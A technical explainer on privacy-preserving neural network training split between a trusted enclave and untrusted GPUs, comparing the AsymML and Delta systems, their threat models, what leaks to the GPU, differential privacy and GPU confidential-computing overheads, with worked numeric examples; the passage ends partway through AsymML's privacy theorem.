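# What an attacker can see and already know when training is split between a trusted enclave and untrusted GPUs

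## Training split between an enclave and untrusted GPUs, and the attacker it assumes

People who train neural networks on sensitive records often rent graphics processors (GPUs) in someone else's data centre, where whoever controls the machine can read the records. Some systems try to limit this exposure by splitting the training between an enclave and the GPUs. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected region of a processor whose memory the machine's owner should be unable to read. It handles the sensitive part of the computation, while ordinary GPUs, which the data owner does not trust, do the heavy arithmetic on the rest.

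*3LegRace* (Niu, Ali and Avestimehr, 2021) proposes one such system, AsymML. It splits the input of each convolutional layer (the main building block of image networks) into a few shared patterns, which stay in the enclave, and a residual, which goes to the GPU with a little random noise added. *All Rivers Run to the Sea* (Niu, Ali and colleagues, 2023) introduces a later system, Delta, which makes this split only once, near the start of the network, and then trains a small model in the enclave and a large one on the GPU.

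Both systems assume a threat model, which defines who the attacker is and what they can do. Privacy claims hold only against that attacker, and an experiment supports them only to the extent that its simulated attacker had everything the threat model allows.

### What an enclave protects

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on serving AI models privately, the hardware makes an enclave's memory inaccessible even to the operating system's kernel, disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, and signs a proof that the expected code is running. This signed proof is called attestation. A hospital can check it before handing over a decryption key, and the signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) adds that the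 hardware also protects the memory's integrity by detecting attempts to corrupt it or restore an old copy of it.

Enclaves differ in how much they isolate. Intel's SGX, which AsymML and Delta both use, isolates part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV isolate an entire virtual machine.

An enclave protects only the data inside its isolated region. Anything it writes in plaintext to disk, ordinary memory or a GPU is as exposed as any other data on the machine. The GPU is a physically separate device, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring it inside the boundary. The GPU can have its own enclave features, or the system can attach a GPU without them as an extension of the enclave on the central processor (CPU). Split training instead leaves the GPU outside and tries to control what it receives.

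### One training step, and why the work is split

A network is a chain of layers, and training repeats the same step many thousands of times on small batches of examples. In the forward pass, each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and hands the resulting array, the activation, to the next layer. The last layer outputs logits, raw scores for each possible class. A loss function compares the logits with the correct labels and reduces the error to one number. The backward pass then runs from the loss towards the input and computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. Finally, the update moves every weight a short distance against its gradient:

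$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here θ stands for the weights, g for their gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Private information enters this process in more than one place. Take a layer that multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to give Y. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_W L = \nabla_Y L \cdot X^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_X L = W^{\top} \cdot \nabla_Y L$$

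The forward pass requires X, and the gradient for the weights has X as a factor. The labels enter through the loss and affect every gradient computed from it. Hiding the original images is therefore only part of protecting the training data.

Almost all of the arithmetic is in large multiplications and convolutions, which GPUs do much faster than CPU enclaves. Niu and colleagues timed AsymML on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.2 million photographs, using an SGX processor and an NVIDIA RTX 5000. It trained up to 7.6 times faster than the enclave alone on VGG networks and 5.8 times faster on ResNets, but was still around 15 times slower than an unprotected GPU. Together, these ratios imply that training in the enclave alone takes roughly a hundred times as long as on the GPU. In the Delta paper, Niu and colleagues report that a training step of a small ResNet on 32 images took 1,372 milliseconds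 in the enclave alone, 237 with AsymML and 62 with Delta.

More recent work reports smaller slowdowns. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that moving whole training runs into a CPU enclave made them 8.0 to 9.2 times slower for language models, enough to turn a week of training into about two months, and about 20 times slower for CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Their baseline was GPU training that already adds privacy noise, so these ratios are not directly comparable with AsymML's.

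Another option is to use a cryptographic scheme that computes on data without decrypting it. The best known is homomorphic encryption. In the AsymML paper, Niu and colleagues judge it impractical for most training, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic reached a similar view in 2025 about running finished models at scale.

### Why GPUs remain untrusted in 2026

A GPU with its own enclave would remove most of the reason for splitting. NVIDIA introduced this feature, which it calls confidential computing, with its Hopper generation (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). It requires a CPU that supports Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The GPU cannot read the CPU's protected memory directly, so software places encrypted copies of the data in a bounce buffer, an unprotected area of memory that both can access, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. A newer protocol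 removes the need for the bounce buffer when both the CPU and the GPU support it.

In September 2026, Ge and colleagues found full enclave support across CPU and GPU only on the latest platforms, such as the Blackwell B200. Hopper's H100 and H200 also support enclaves, but the bounce buffers slow training considerably. The older V100 and A100 have no enclave support, and neither does the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Data centres replace GPUs slowly, and Ge and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect protected GPUs everywhere in the near future.

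Trusted execution on GPUs can slow training severely when several GPUs train one model together. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, traced the slowdown to how the GPUs combine their gradients. The GPUs pass pieces around a ring, encrypting each piece as it leaves one chip package and decrypting it as it enters the next. With n GPUs, each GPU performs 4(n − 1) of these operations per round. A training step takes 5 rounds for ResNet-50 and 142 for the language model GPT-2 XL, or 60 and 1,704 operations per GPU when there are four GPUs. Lee and colleagues found that training steps were 8.68 times slower on average and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger groups reduced the GPT-2 XL slowdown to about 3 times.

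These numbers come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not released drivers for the set-up, so Lee and colleagues wrote the encryption routines themselves and compared them with one real H100. Training times agreed to within 16% for the image networks and about 1.3% on average for the language models. The comparison could not cover traffic between GPUs, which NVIDIA's own hardware may encrypt faster. NVIDIA also offers a mode for eight-GPU Hopper machines that runs faster by leaving the links between the GPUs unencrypted. This changes the threat model, because someone who taps those links can read what the GPUs exchange.

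Confidential mode slows training much less on Blackwell GPUs than on earlier ones. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a training penalty of 11 to 13% for two models of about 40 billion parameters in 16-bit arithmetic, and 24% for one of them in 8-bit arithmetic. The penalty for running finished models was 1 to 3% with a good configuration and 30 to 40% with a poor one. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% for serving a large language model on the newer B300. Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantee as given and measured only performance, on a single machine. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. How much this slows a large training run is an open question.

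NVIDIA already sells the next generation, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. It advertises protection across the entire rack and lists the rack as in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Confidential Bare Metal, an option for developers who run frontier models on other companies' infrastructure.

The assumption that GPUs are untrusted therefore applies to fewer cases than it did when AsymML appeared. An organisation that can rent B200s will probably do better to train inside the GPU's own enclave, which slows training by 10 or 20%, than to accept AsymML's slowdown. The assumption still fits the large stock of older and cheaper cards. It also fits data owners who would rather not depend on NVIDIA's design, which the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. New systems still make the assumption. For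 example, *SpliTEE* (2026), which splits inference on a trained language model between an enclave and a GPU, assumes that the enclave is trusted and that the service provider can see everything on the GPU.

### The attacker that AsymML and Delta assume

A threat model for split training must specify what the attacker can see, what they already know and what they can alter. These can vary independently, and a change in any of them can make a safe design unsafe.

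Niu and colleagues base AsymML's five-clause threat model on the capabilities of common enclaves such as SGX. It begins with an attacker who may compromise the operating system the enclave runs under but cannot breach the enclave itself. This attacker could be a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder with full administrative rights.

The attacker is assumed to have access to the disk, the runtime stack, the memory outside the enclave, and the communication between the trusted and untrusted environments. Encrypting that communication would not help against an attacker who also reads the GPU's memory, because the GPU needs the numbers unencrypted to multiply them. Data must therefore be safe for the attacker to see in the form in which it leaves the enclave.

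AsymML assumes that the attacker may also obtain the model's parameters and gradients during training, and analyse how they relate to the training data. The attacker can therefore freely run the model, differentiate it and test guesses against it. The fourth assumption is that the attacker can see the data in the untrusted environment, mainly the noisy residuals, and infer whatever it can from them about the training data.

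The last of the five clauses covers prior knowledge and is the vaguest. The attacker may "gain some knowledge of the training dataset (e.g., labels)" and use public or online resources to improve the attack. The clause doesn't specify whether the attacker has every label or a few, or how closely the public images may resemble the private ones. Both matter a great deal for reconstruction, and the experimenter has to set both when building an attack.

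None of the clauses makes clear what the attacker may alter. An attacker who controls the operating system could presumably tamper with what the GPU returns, and AsymML's enclave simply adds the GPU's results to its own. But Niu and colleagues test only passive attacks, in which the simulated attacker reads and computes but never sends back a false result. The privacy evidence for AsymML is therefore best taken as applying to an attacker who only observes.

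AsymML's threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from the physical or technical by-products of a computation. It lists physical signals such as power consumption and electromagnetic leaks. Later in the paper, Niu and colleagues assume more broadly that the enclave is secure against side channels, and they cite an attack on SGX that exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. The broader assumption matters because an attacker who controls the operating system is well placed to try such attacks without measuring equipment.

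In Delta, Niu and colleagues assume that nobody can gain unauthorised access to the data and models in the private environment, which can be an enclave or the user's own computer. The public server is semi-honest, or "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as possible from what it receives. Such a server alters nothing, whereas AsymML leaves open whether the attacker can. Niu and colleagues remark that methods for checking outsourced computation could extend Delta to malicious parties, but Delta does not include them.

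Side channels are out of scope for Delta too, and so is denial of service. Excluding denial of service does little to weaken privacy, because whoever runs a machine can always switch it off, and a halted training run reveals nothing more about the records. Delta's threat model includes no assumption about prior knowledge. The experiments add one by giving the simulated attackers residuals and some sample data.

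A semi-honest attacker can read everything but does not tamper with anything. This fits some realistic cases, such as a provider that keeps copies of customers' data, or a thief who later obtains a dump of the GPU's memory. It fits badly where the operator gains from cheating, which is the case Ge and colleagues study. Their attacker is the company doing the training, which has no need to spy on its users because it already receives their records. They worry that the company will return forged gradients to avoid the privacy noise it has promised to apply, because the noise makes its model worse.

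The table compares AsymML and Delta with SpliTEE and with the threat model that Lee and colleagues adopt from NVIDIA for GPUs that have their own enclaves.

| Setting | Attacker sees | Attacker knows beforehand | Attacker may alter | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsymML | Everything outside the enclave, traffic to and from it, parameters, gradients | Some facts such as labels; public resources | Left open | Side channels |
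| Delta | Whatever the public server receives | Left open | Nothing | Side channels, denial of service |
| SpliTEE | Everything sent to the GPU or computed there | The language model, which the provider owns | Nothing | Theft of the model by its users |
| GPUs with enclaves | Encrypted traffic between chips; the host's own software | Left open | That traffic and that software | Side channels |

### The attacks, and differential privacy

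In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to search for inputs that resemble its training examples. In the version that Niu and colleagues ran against AsymML, the attacker trains an image generator with the help of public pictures, then searches for generated images that look realistic and that the target model confidently assigns to a known label. The resulting image may be a typical member of a class or close to a particular training image, and only the second directly exposes an individual.

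Gradient inversion tries to reconstruct training examples from the gradients they produced. The attacker feeds a guess through the network, compares the resulting gradients with the observed ones, adjusts the guess to shrink the difference, and repeats. The attack can happen at any stage of training, and Niu and colleagues single out the initial, untrained network as a target.

Membership inference attacks try to determine only whether a given record was in the training set. If a model was trained on the patients of a cancer clinic, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient there. Many versions of the attack use the model's output probabilities, because networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

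Differential privacy (DP) takes the opposite approach and sets a limit for all attacks at once. It applies to a randomised procedure M that turns a dataset into something the attacker may see. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. In the form that Ge and colleagues give, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

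A small ε means the output looks nearly the same with or without any one person's record, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit ε sets. Suppose δ is negligible and an attacker starts with even odds on whether a record was in the dataset. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 73% sure if ε is 1, and at most 80% sure if ε is 1.4. Niu and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.00001 in the AsymML experiments, and the Delta paper reports its attack results at ε = 1.4.

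The inequality has no term for prior knowledge, so the bound holds whatever labels, public images or models the attacker already has. This is a major advantage over testing against particular attacks. However, the bound restricts only what a single record contributes, so an attacker may still learn what the records have in common, such as the general look of the scans from one hospital.

Everything also depends on what M releases. The usual method for training, DP-SGD, computes the gradient of each example separately, scales it down if its length exceeds a fixed bound C, adds up the batch and then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C:

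$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

B is the batch and σ sets the amount of noise. The procedure outputs the trained model, and the guarantee protects the records from anyone who later studies that model. AsymML and Delta instead add noise to the residuals before they reach the GPU, and Niu and colleagues point out in the Delta paper that their setting differs from DP-SGD's for this reason. A guarantee about the noisy residuals covers everything the attacker sees only if nothing else the attacker sees depends on the private data. If the attacker also sees gradients that the enclave computes from the labels, or from activations kept inside the enclave, those gradients would need a separate argument.

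## What one training step puts on the GPU

AsymML sends the GPU most of the work of a network's convolutional layers. Such a layer takes a stack of N channels, each a grid of h × w numbers. When a colour photograph enters the network, the channels are its red, green and blue values. Deeper in the network there may be hundreds of channels, each recording where some learned feature appears. The layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the channels and adds up the results. Its i-th output channel is

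$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} X_j \circledast W_{i,j}$$

where ⊛ stands for convolution. The operation is linear, so if the input is the sum of two arrays, the output is the sum of their two outputs. An enclave can therefore process one part of the input while a GPU processes the other, and adding the results gives the output of the undivided layer.

### How AsymML splits the input

The channels of one layer tend to resemble each other, and AsymML uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find what they share. The enclave flattens each channel into a row, which gives a matrix with N rows and hw columns, and factors it:

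$$\overline{X} = U \cdot \mathrm{diag}(s) \cdot V^{*}$$

V holds the shared patterns. Reshaped into grids, they become what Niu and colleagues call principal channels, written X′ₚ. The singular values s rank the patterns by how much they contribute. Every original channel is a weighted sum of the patterns, and the weight of pattern p in channel j is $a_{j,p} = s_p\,U(j,p)$. The enclave keeps the first R patterns as the low-rank part and treats the rest as the residual:

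$$X_j^{(T)} = \sum_{p=1}^{R} a_{j,p}\,X'_p, \qquad X_j^{(U)} = X_j - X_j^{(T)} = \sum_{p=R+1}^{N} a_{j,p}\,X'_p$$

It then adds independent Gaussian noise Z to the residual and sends X(U) + Z to the GPU. The noise is meant to provide a privacy guarantee, which needs separate examination.

For example, suppose two channels with four positions each hold (10, 8, 6, 4) and (5, 4, 3, 2.4). If the first channel is the shared pattern, with coefficients 1 and 0.5 for the two channels, the low-rank part is (10, 8, 6, 4) and (5, 4, 3, 2). Subtracting it leaves 0.4 in the last position of the second channel and zeros elsewhere. The norm of the whole input, the square root of its summed squares, is about 16.5, so the residual's norm is about 2.4% of the input's. This hand-picked fit keeps the numbers round. A true SVD would leave a slightly smaller residual, about 2.1%, but spread over all eight positions.

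An exact SVD at every layer would take the enclave more time than the split saves, so AsymML approximates it by finding one pattern at a time. It fixes a guess at the pattern and solves for the best coefficients, then fixes the coefficients and solves for the best pattern. It then subtracts that pattern's contribution and looks for the next. Niu and colleagues found that one or two rounds per pattern are usually enough when the search starts from a good guess, such as the output of the preceding layer. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to R.

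To choose R, they define a measure that they call SVD-channel entropy:

$$\mu_X = -\log_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \bar{s}_j^{\,2}, \qquad \bar{s}_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_i s_i}$$

μ is close to 0 if one pattern dominates, and it is log₂ N if all N patterns matter equally. They prove that if each singular value is smaller than the previous one by a constant factor, 2^μ patterns, rounded up, hold at least 97% of the input's energy (its summed squares). Niu's doctoral defence slides, *Striking the Balance*, give an example with three normalised singular values of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.007. Here μ is 0.17, so 2^μ rounds up to two patterns.

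In the experiments, AsymML keeps only one pattern at the first layer (R = 1), which in Niu's example would leave a residual with about 5% of the norm. R then doubles with every further convolutional layer in VGG networks and with every block of layers in ResNets, because a 3 × 3 kernel combines shifted copies of each channel. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, Niu and colleagues measured a rise in entropy of about 1, which corresponds to twice as many patterns.

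### The forward pass

The enclave convolves the low-rank part. Since all N channels are mixtures of the same R patterns, it can combine the kernels first and then convolve each pattern once per output channel:

$$Y_i^{(T)} = \sum_{p=1}^{R} X'_p \circledast W'_{i,p}, \qquad W'_{i,p} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{j,p}\,W_{i,j}$$

This takes R convolutions per output channel, compared with N in the original layer. The GPU still runs a convolution of the original size on the noisy residual, which requires the weights W in plaintext.

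Suppose the layer in this example has one output channel and single-weight kernels, 1 for the first input channel and 2 for the second. The undivided layer would output (20, 16, 12, 8.8). The enclave combines the weights into 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and multiplies the shared pattern by it, which gives (20, 16, 12, 8). Without noise, the GPU would return (0, 0, 0, 0.8), and adding this to the enclave's result would give exactly the undivided layer's output. If the noise had raised the 0.4 to 0.5, the GPU would return 1.0 in the last position, and the merged output there would be 9.0. AsymML's enclave does not subtract the effect of the noise, so the network has to learn despite it.

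After the merge, the enclave applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and any pooling, which shrinks each channel by summarising neighbouring values. The two parts must be merged after every convolution because ReLU is non-linear, so the enclave and the GPU cannot each apply it to their own part. For example, ReLU(3 − 5) is 0, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−5) is 3. ReLU and pooling also change the patterns that the channels share, so the enclave must decompose the result again before the next convolution. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so one forward pass takes 13 round trips between the enclave and the GPU.

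AsymML could avoid all of this by discarding the residuals and training on the low-rank part alone. Niu and colleagues tried this and got high accuracy on CIFAR-10, but adding the noisy residuals raised it by 1.45 percentage points for VGG-16 and 2.59 for ResNet-18. The improvement was slightly larger on ImageNet.

### The backward pass

The enclave takes the gradient from the layer above and backpropagates it through pooling and ReLU, whose derivatives depend on merged activations that only the enclave holds. This gives the gradient with respect to the convolution's output, ∇_Y L, which AsymML then has to use to compute the gradients with respect to the layer's input and weights.

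The input gradient needs only ∇_Y L and the weights:

$$\nabla_{X_i} L = \sum_{j} \nabla_{Y_j} L \circledast \mathrm{rot}_{180}(W_{j,i})$$

Here rot₁₈₀ rotates the kernel by 180 degrees. X does not appear in the formula, and AsymML leaves the whole computation to the GPU. Niu and Avestimehr (2021) justify this in *AsymmetricML*, an early workshop version of the system, on the grounds that the step "usually will not reveal information in X". It can still leak information because the GPU has to receive ∇_Y L, which depends on the private activations and the label, and gradients can reveal a good deal about the inputs that produced them.

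X does appear in the weight gradient, so AsymML divides that computation in the same way as the forward pass:

$$\nabla_{W_{i,j}} L = \underbrace{X_j^{(T)} \circledast \nabla_{Y_i} L}_{\text{enclave}} + \underbrace{\left(X_j^{(U)} + Z_j\right) \circledast \nabla_{Y_i} L}_{\text{GPU}}$$

If we ignore the noise and ∇_Y L in the example is (0.1, 0, 0, −0.2), the correct gradient for the second weight is 5 × 0.1 − 2.4 × 0.2 = 0.02. The enclave computes 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from its rounded version of the channel, the GPU computes 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08 from the residual, and the two add up to 0.02. The GPU also multiplies ∇_Y L by the weights to get the input gradients, (0.1, 0, 0, −0.2) for the first channel and (0.2, 0, 0, −0.4) for the second. These go back to the enclave, which carries them down to the next layer.

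The enclave merges the two shares of the weight gradient. PyTorch, which coordinates the run from outside the enclave, then updates the weights. The GPU needs the new weights for the next step, so an attacker who compares them with the old ones can work out the combined gradient, including the enclave's share.

### What an attacker on the GPU can read

The table lists the quantities of one convolutional layer, and the logits at the end of the network.

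| Quantity in AsymML | Computed by | Visible on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Weights W | PyTorch, after each step | Yes, in plaintext |
| Noisy residual X(U) + Z | Enclave | Yes |
| Partial output Y(U) | GPU | Yes |
| Gradient with respect to the output, ∇_Y L | Enclave | Yes |
| Gradient with respect to the input, ∇_X L | GPU | Yes |
| Partial weight gradient from the noisy residual | GPU | Yes |
| Low-rank part X(T) and its output Y(T) | Enclave | No |
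| Residual before noise | Enclave | No |
| Merged output and activations | Enclave | No |
| Partial weight gradient from X(T) | Enclave | Not sent, but recoverable from weight changes |
| Logits | Enclave | No, by design |

Half of the visible quantities add no new information, because anyone who has the weights, the noisy residual and ∇_Y L can compute the partial output, the input gradient and the partial weight gradient. AsymML adds noise only to the residual. It sends ∇_Y L without noise, although the enclave computed it using the merged activations. In a network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales each channel), the zeros that the enclave introduces into the gradient show where the hidden activations were negative, because ReLU's derivative is zero for negative inputs.

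The entry for the logits is less certain than the others. In the AsymML paper, Niu and colleagues state that the enclave secures the logits and conclude that membership inference attacks based on output probabilities fail. But they also say that their implementation computes the loss in PyTorch, which would need the logits, and they don't explain how the logits stay secured. Anyone who builds on AsymML should check where the loss is computed before assuming the logits are hidden.

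### The cost of crossing at every layer

In the workshop paper, Niu and Avestimehr timed one VGG-16 training step on 32 ImageNet pictures. The step took 0.073 seconds on the GPU alone, 8.28 seconds in the enclave alone, and 1.78 seconds when split between them with the enclave keeping at least 97% of each input's energy. They then halved the number of patterns in the enclave, which left it with about 80% of the energy. This cut the enclave's arithmetic nearly in half, but the step still took 1.55 seconds, only 13% less. They traced the bottleneck to switching between the enclave and the GPU and to moving data between them.

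The full AsymML system achieves a speedup of up to 7.6 times over enclave-only training, compared with 5.4 times in the workshop paper. Transfers between the enclave and the GPU still slow it the most. Niu and colleagues found that transfers dominate the running time in the early layers, where the channels are largest, and that the problem is worse in the backward pass because weight gradients have to move as well as input gradients. Their implementation merges pooling with the ReLU before it to save some transfers. They also suggest hardware in which the CPU and GPU share one memory.

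Niu later put AsymML under the heading "Still Not Good Enough", citing the heavy communication at every layer and the formal privacy guarantee on the public side. In 2026, Ge and colleagues still warn that moving in and out of CPU enclaves can add a lot of overhead. *SpliTEE* crosses the enclave boundary repeatedly when it runs language models. It sends nearly all multiplications by the model's weight matrices to the GPU and passes the inputs and results through memory that both sides share.

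### Delta splits once

In AsymML, the enclave and the GPU together compute the original network, apart from the noise, so they have to combine their results at every ReLU. Delta instead trains two networks side by side, each with its own ReLUs, and adds their logits at the end, so the sum is no longer equivalent to the original network.

Delta has three parts. A backbone (the first convolutional layer in the ResNet experiments) turns each picture into an activation. A small main model processes the low-dimensional part of that activation. Both run in the private environment. A large residual model, made up of the remaining layers of the original ResNet, runs on the public GPU.

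The decomposition starts with an SVD, as in AsymML, and keeps 8 patterns on the CIFAR datasets and 12 on ImageNet. It then compresses each of these patterns with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a block of numbers as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying waves. On ImageNet, Delta divides each 56 × 56 pattern into blocks of 14 × 14 and keeps the 7 × 7 lowest frequencies of each block. The private side is left with patterns of 28 × 28. In the notation of Niu and colleagues, with Uⁱ for the coefficients and Vⁱ for the i-th of c patterns, the GPU's share is

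$$\mathrm{IR}_{\mathrm{res}} = \sum_{i=r+1}^{c} s_i\,U^i\,V^i \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i\,U^i\,V^i_{\mathrm{DCT\,res}}$$

The first sum contains the patterns that the SVD discards, and the second contains the high frequencies of the patterns that it keeps. Delta scales this residual down if its norm exceeds a bound C, adds Gaussian noise N, and keeps a single bit per entry:

$$\mathrm{IR}_{\mathrm{quant}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{IR}_{\mathrm{res}} + N \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

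For an ImageNet picture, the first layer of a ResNet-18 gives 64 channels of 56 × 56, or about 200,000 entries. These take 25 kilobytes as single bits, compared with the 800 they would take as ordinary 32-bit numbers.

The same two channels as before show the difference from AsymML. Delta transforms square blocks, but a row of four positions is enough to illustrate the method. The cosine transform of (10, 8, 6, 4) is (14, 4.46, 0, 0.32), and the private side keeps the first two numbers. The leftover 0.32 corresponds to the pattern (0.09, −0.21, 0.21, −0.09), which is the first channel's residual. The second channel's residual is half of that plus the 0.4 from the hand-picked fit, or (0.04, −0.10, 0.10, 0.36). Together, the two residuals have about 3% of the input's norm. Without noise, the GPU would receive the bits 1010 and 1011. These no longer show that 0.36 was larger than the other entries,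 and noise would flip some of the bits.

Delta trains in two stages. In the first, it trains the backbone and the main model in the private environment and sends nothing out. It then freezes the backbone, computes the residuals of the whole training set, and, just once, adds noise to them and quantises them. In the second stage, the residual model trains on these stored bits while the main model continues to train in the private environment. Because the backbone no longer changes, it needs no gradient from the GPU.

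The main model needs little computation because its inputs have few independent patterns. Delta replaces a convolution with n output channels with one that has q, followed by 1 × 1 kernels that combine those q channels into n. In the first blocks of ResNet-18, n is 64 and q is 16, which reduces the multiplications per position from 36,864 to 10,240. Across the network, the backbone and main model need 48 million multiply-and-add operations per picture, compared with 547 million for the residual model.

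### Separate gradients for the public model

Adding the logits creates a risk in the backward pass. Let z_main and z_res be the logits of the two models and y the correct label, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, gives

$$o_{\mathrm{tot}}(i) = \frac{e^{z_{\mathrm{main}}(i) + z_{\mathrm{res}}(i)}}{\sum_j e^{z_{\mathrm{main}}(j) + z_{\mathrm{res}}(j)}}, \qquad o_{\mathrm{res}}(i) = \frac{e^{z_{\mathrm{res}}(i)}}{\sum_j e^{z_{\mathrm{res}}(j)}}$$

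Ordinary training would send o_tot − y to both models. With two classes, private logits (2, 0), public logits (0.5, 0) and the first class correct, the combined probabilities are 0.924 and 0.076, so the GPU would receive (−0.076, 0.076). The negative entry marks the true class, and adding 1 to it recovers the probability 0.924. The logarithm of 0.924/0.076 is 2.5. Subtracting the public model's gap of 0.5 leaves 2, the gap between the private logits.

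Delta prevents this by computing a different gradient for each model:

$$g_{\mathrm{main}} = o_{\mathrm{tot}} - y, \qquad g_{\mathrm{res}} = o_{\mathrm{res}} - y$$

In the example, the residual model trains on the gradient (−0.378, 0.378), which depends only on its own logits and the label. The drawback is that the public model learns as if it were alone, and takes a large step even when the private model already has the right answer. The gradient also still contains the label, and an attacker who knows the public logits can recover the label from it.

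### Comparing AsymML and Delta

Delta's single crossing and small private model cut the training step from AsymML's 237 milliseconds to 62. Niu and colleagues report that the forward pass took 20 milliseconds and the backward pass 42. Nearly all of the step was spent running the two models in parallel, and the small private model was the slower of the two despite doing much less arithmetic.

The speed comes with a different exposure.

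| What reaches the GPU | AsymML | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals | From every convolutional layer, at every step, as noisy numbers | From one layer, once per training image, as noisy bits |
| Weights | The convolutional layers of the whole network | The residual model only |
| Gradients | Computed from the full network's prediction | Computed from the residual model's prediction |
| Logits | None, by design | Those of the residual model |

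Delta exposes less than AsymML in most respects. An attacker on Delta's GPU never obtains the backbone or the main model, so they cannot run the complete network on a guessed picture. AsymML's attacker can, because under its threat model they have all the parameters. AsymML also sends a fresh set of residuals for every picture on each pass over the data, and it trained for up to 200 passes on CIFAR-10. Delta's attacker gets one set of bits per picture, however long the training lasts.

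Delta, though, exposes more than AsymML does when it comes to logits. Its GPU holds a complete classifier trained on the private pictures' residuals, along with that classifier's scores for each one. Membership inference usually uses these scores, and AsymML is designed to withhold them.

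## The residuals and the noise added to them

AsymML and Delta both let the attacker read a residual of every training picture. To make this safe, Niu and colleagues rely on the residual being small compared with the picture and on the enclave adding random noise, which should give a differential privacy guarantee.

### Why the residuals are small

The channels of a picture overlap heavily. A bright patch of sky is bright in red, green and blue, so a single brightness pattern describes most of all three channels. Deeper in the network, the channels overlap because each one mixes the same inputs. In the AsymML paper, Niu and colleagues prove that if R patterns describe the input of a layer with 1 × 1 kernels, R patterns also describe its output. Average pooling does not raise the number of patterns, and batch normalisation adds at most one. They found no such bound for ReLU, so they measured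 its effect in an untrained VGG-19 and saw almost no change in entropy.

The result that 2^μ patterns hold at least 97% of the energy needs a stricter assumption, that each singular value is the same fraction b of the one before it. With many channels, 2^μ then equals (1 + b)/(1 − b). If b is one half, 2^μ is three, and the patterns after the first three hold (1/4)³ of the energy, or 1.6%. Niu and colleagues argue that natural images usually fit this assumption. A long, flat tail of small singular values breaks the result. For example, if a layer has 64 channels, with one singular value of 1 and 63 of 0.05, the formula gives 15 patterns, which hold only 89% of the energy.

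A residual's share of the energy is the square of its share of the norm, so the residual looks smaller when measured by energy. With b at one half, the residual has 1.6% of the energy but 12.5% of the norm. A guarantee of 97% of the energy allows a residual with up to 17% of the norm. AsymML's privacy theorem depends on the norm, and the experiments assume a ratio of at most 5%, which would require the enclave to keep at least 99.75% of the energy. Niu and colleagues list the 5% as a parameter without explaining how they arrived at it. The 5% limit has to hold for every picture in the dataset, including unusually colourful ones whose channels have little in common.

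### What a small residual can still show

SVD ranks patterns by energy, which depends on area as well as contrast. For example, a picture of 32 × 32 pixels might have the value 1 everywhere in all three channels, except along a vertical line one pixel wide, where the red value is 1.3. If the enclave keeps one pattern, the residual has 2.4% of the picture's norm, less than half of what AsymML allows for. Yet the residual contains almost nothing but the line, where its values are about 0.2 in red and −0.1 in green and blue.

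An attacker who receives this residual without noise can multiply it until the line is easy to see. Its small size helps only because a smaller residual needs less noise to hide it.

Delta's residuals contain fine detail by design, because the cosine transform moves the high frequencies of each pattern into them, and edges and textures consist largely of high frequencies. In the Delta paper, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the residuals may retain some of this information, and their simulated attacker recovered the outlines of some objects when they left out the noise. They also tried a similar decomposition on language. Using a fifth of the patterns in the word vectors of an 80-word text, they rebuilt the whole text with one change, from "is" to "are". The main patterns were therefore enough to recover almost all of the text, but the remainder can contain the information that distinguishes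 one word from another.

### AsymML's guarantee

AsymML's theorem states how much noise makes a batch of residuals differentially private. The amount depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that removing one record can change what the enclave sends. Niu and colleagues model removal by replacing the record with zeros, so the sensitivity is the norm of the largest residual:

$$\Delta \le \xi \cdot \max_i \lVert X^i \rVert$$

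Here ξ is the upper bound on the ratio between a residual's norm and its picture's norm, which the experiments set to 0.05. The theorem gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the noise has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\Delta^2 \ln(1.25\,q/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

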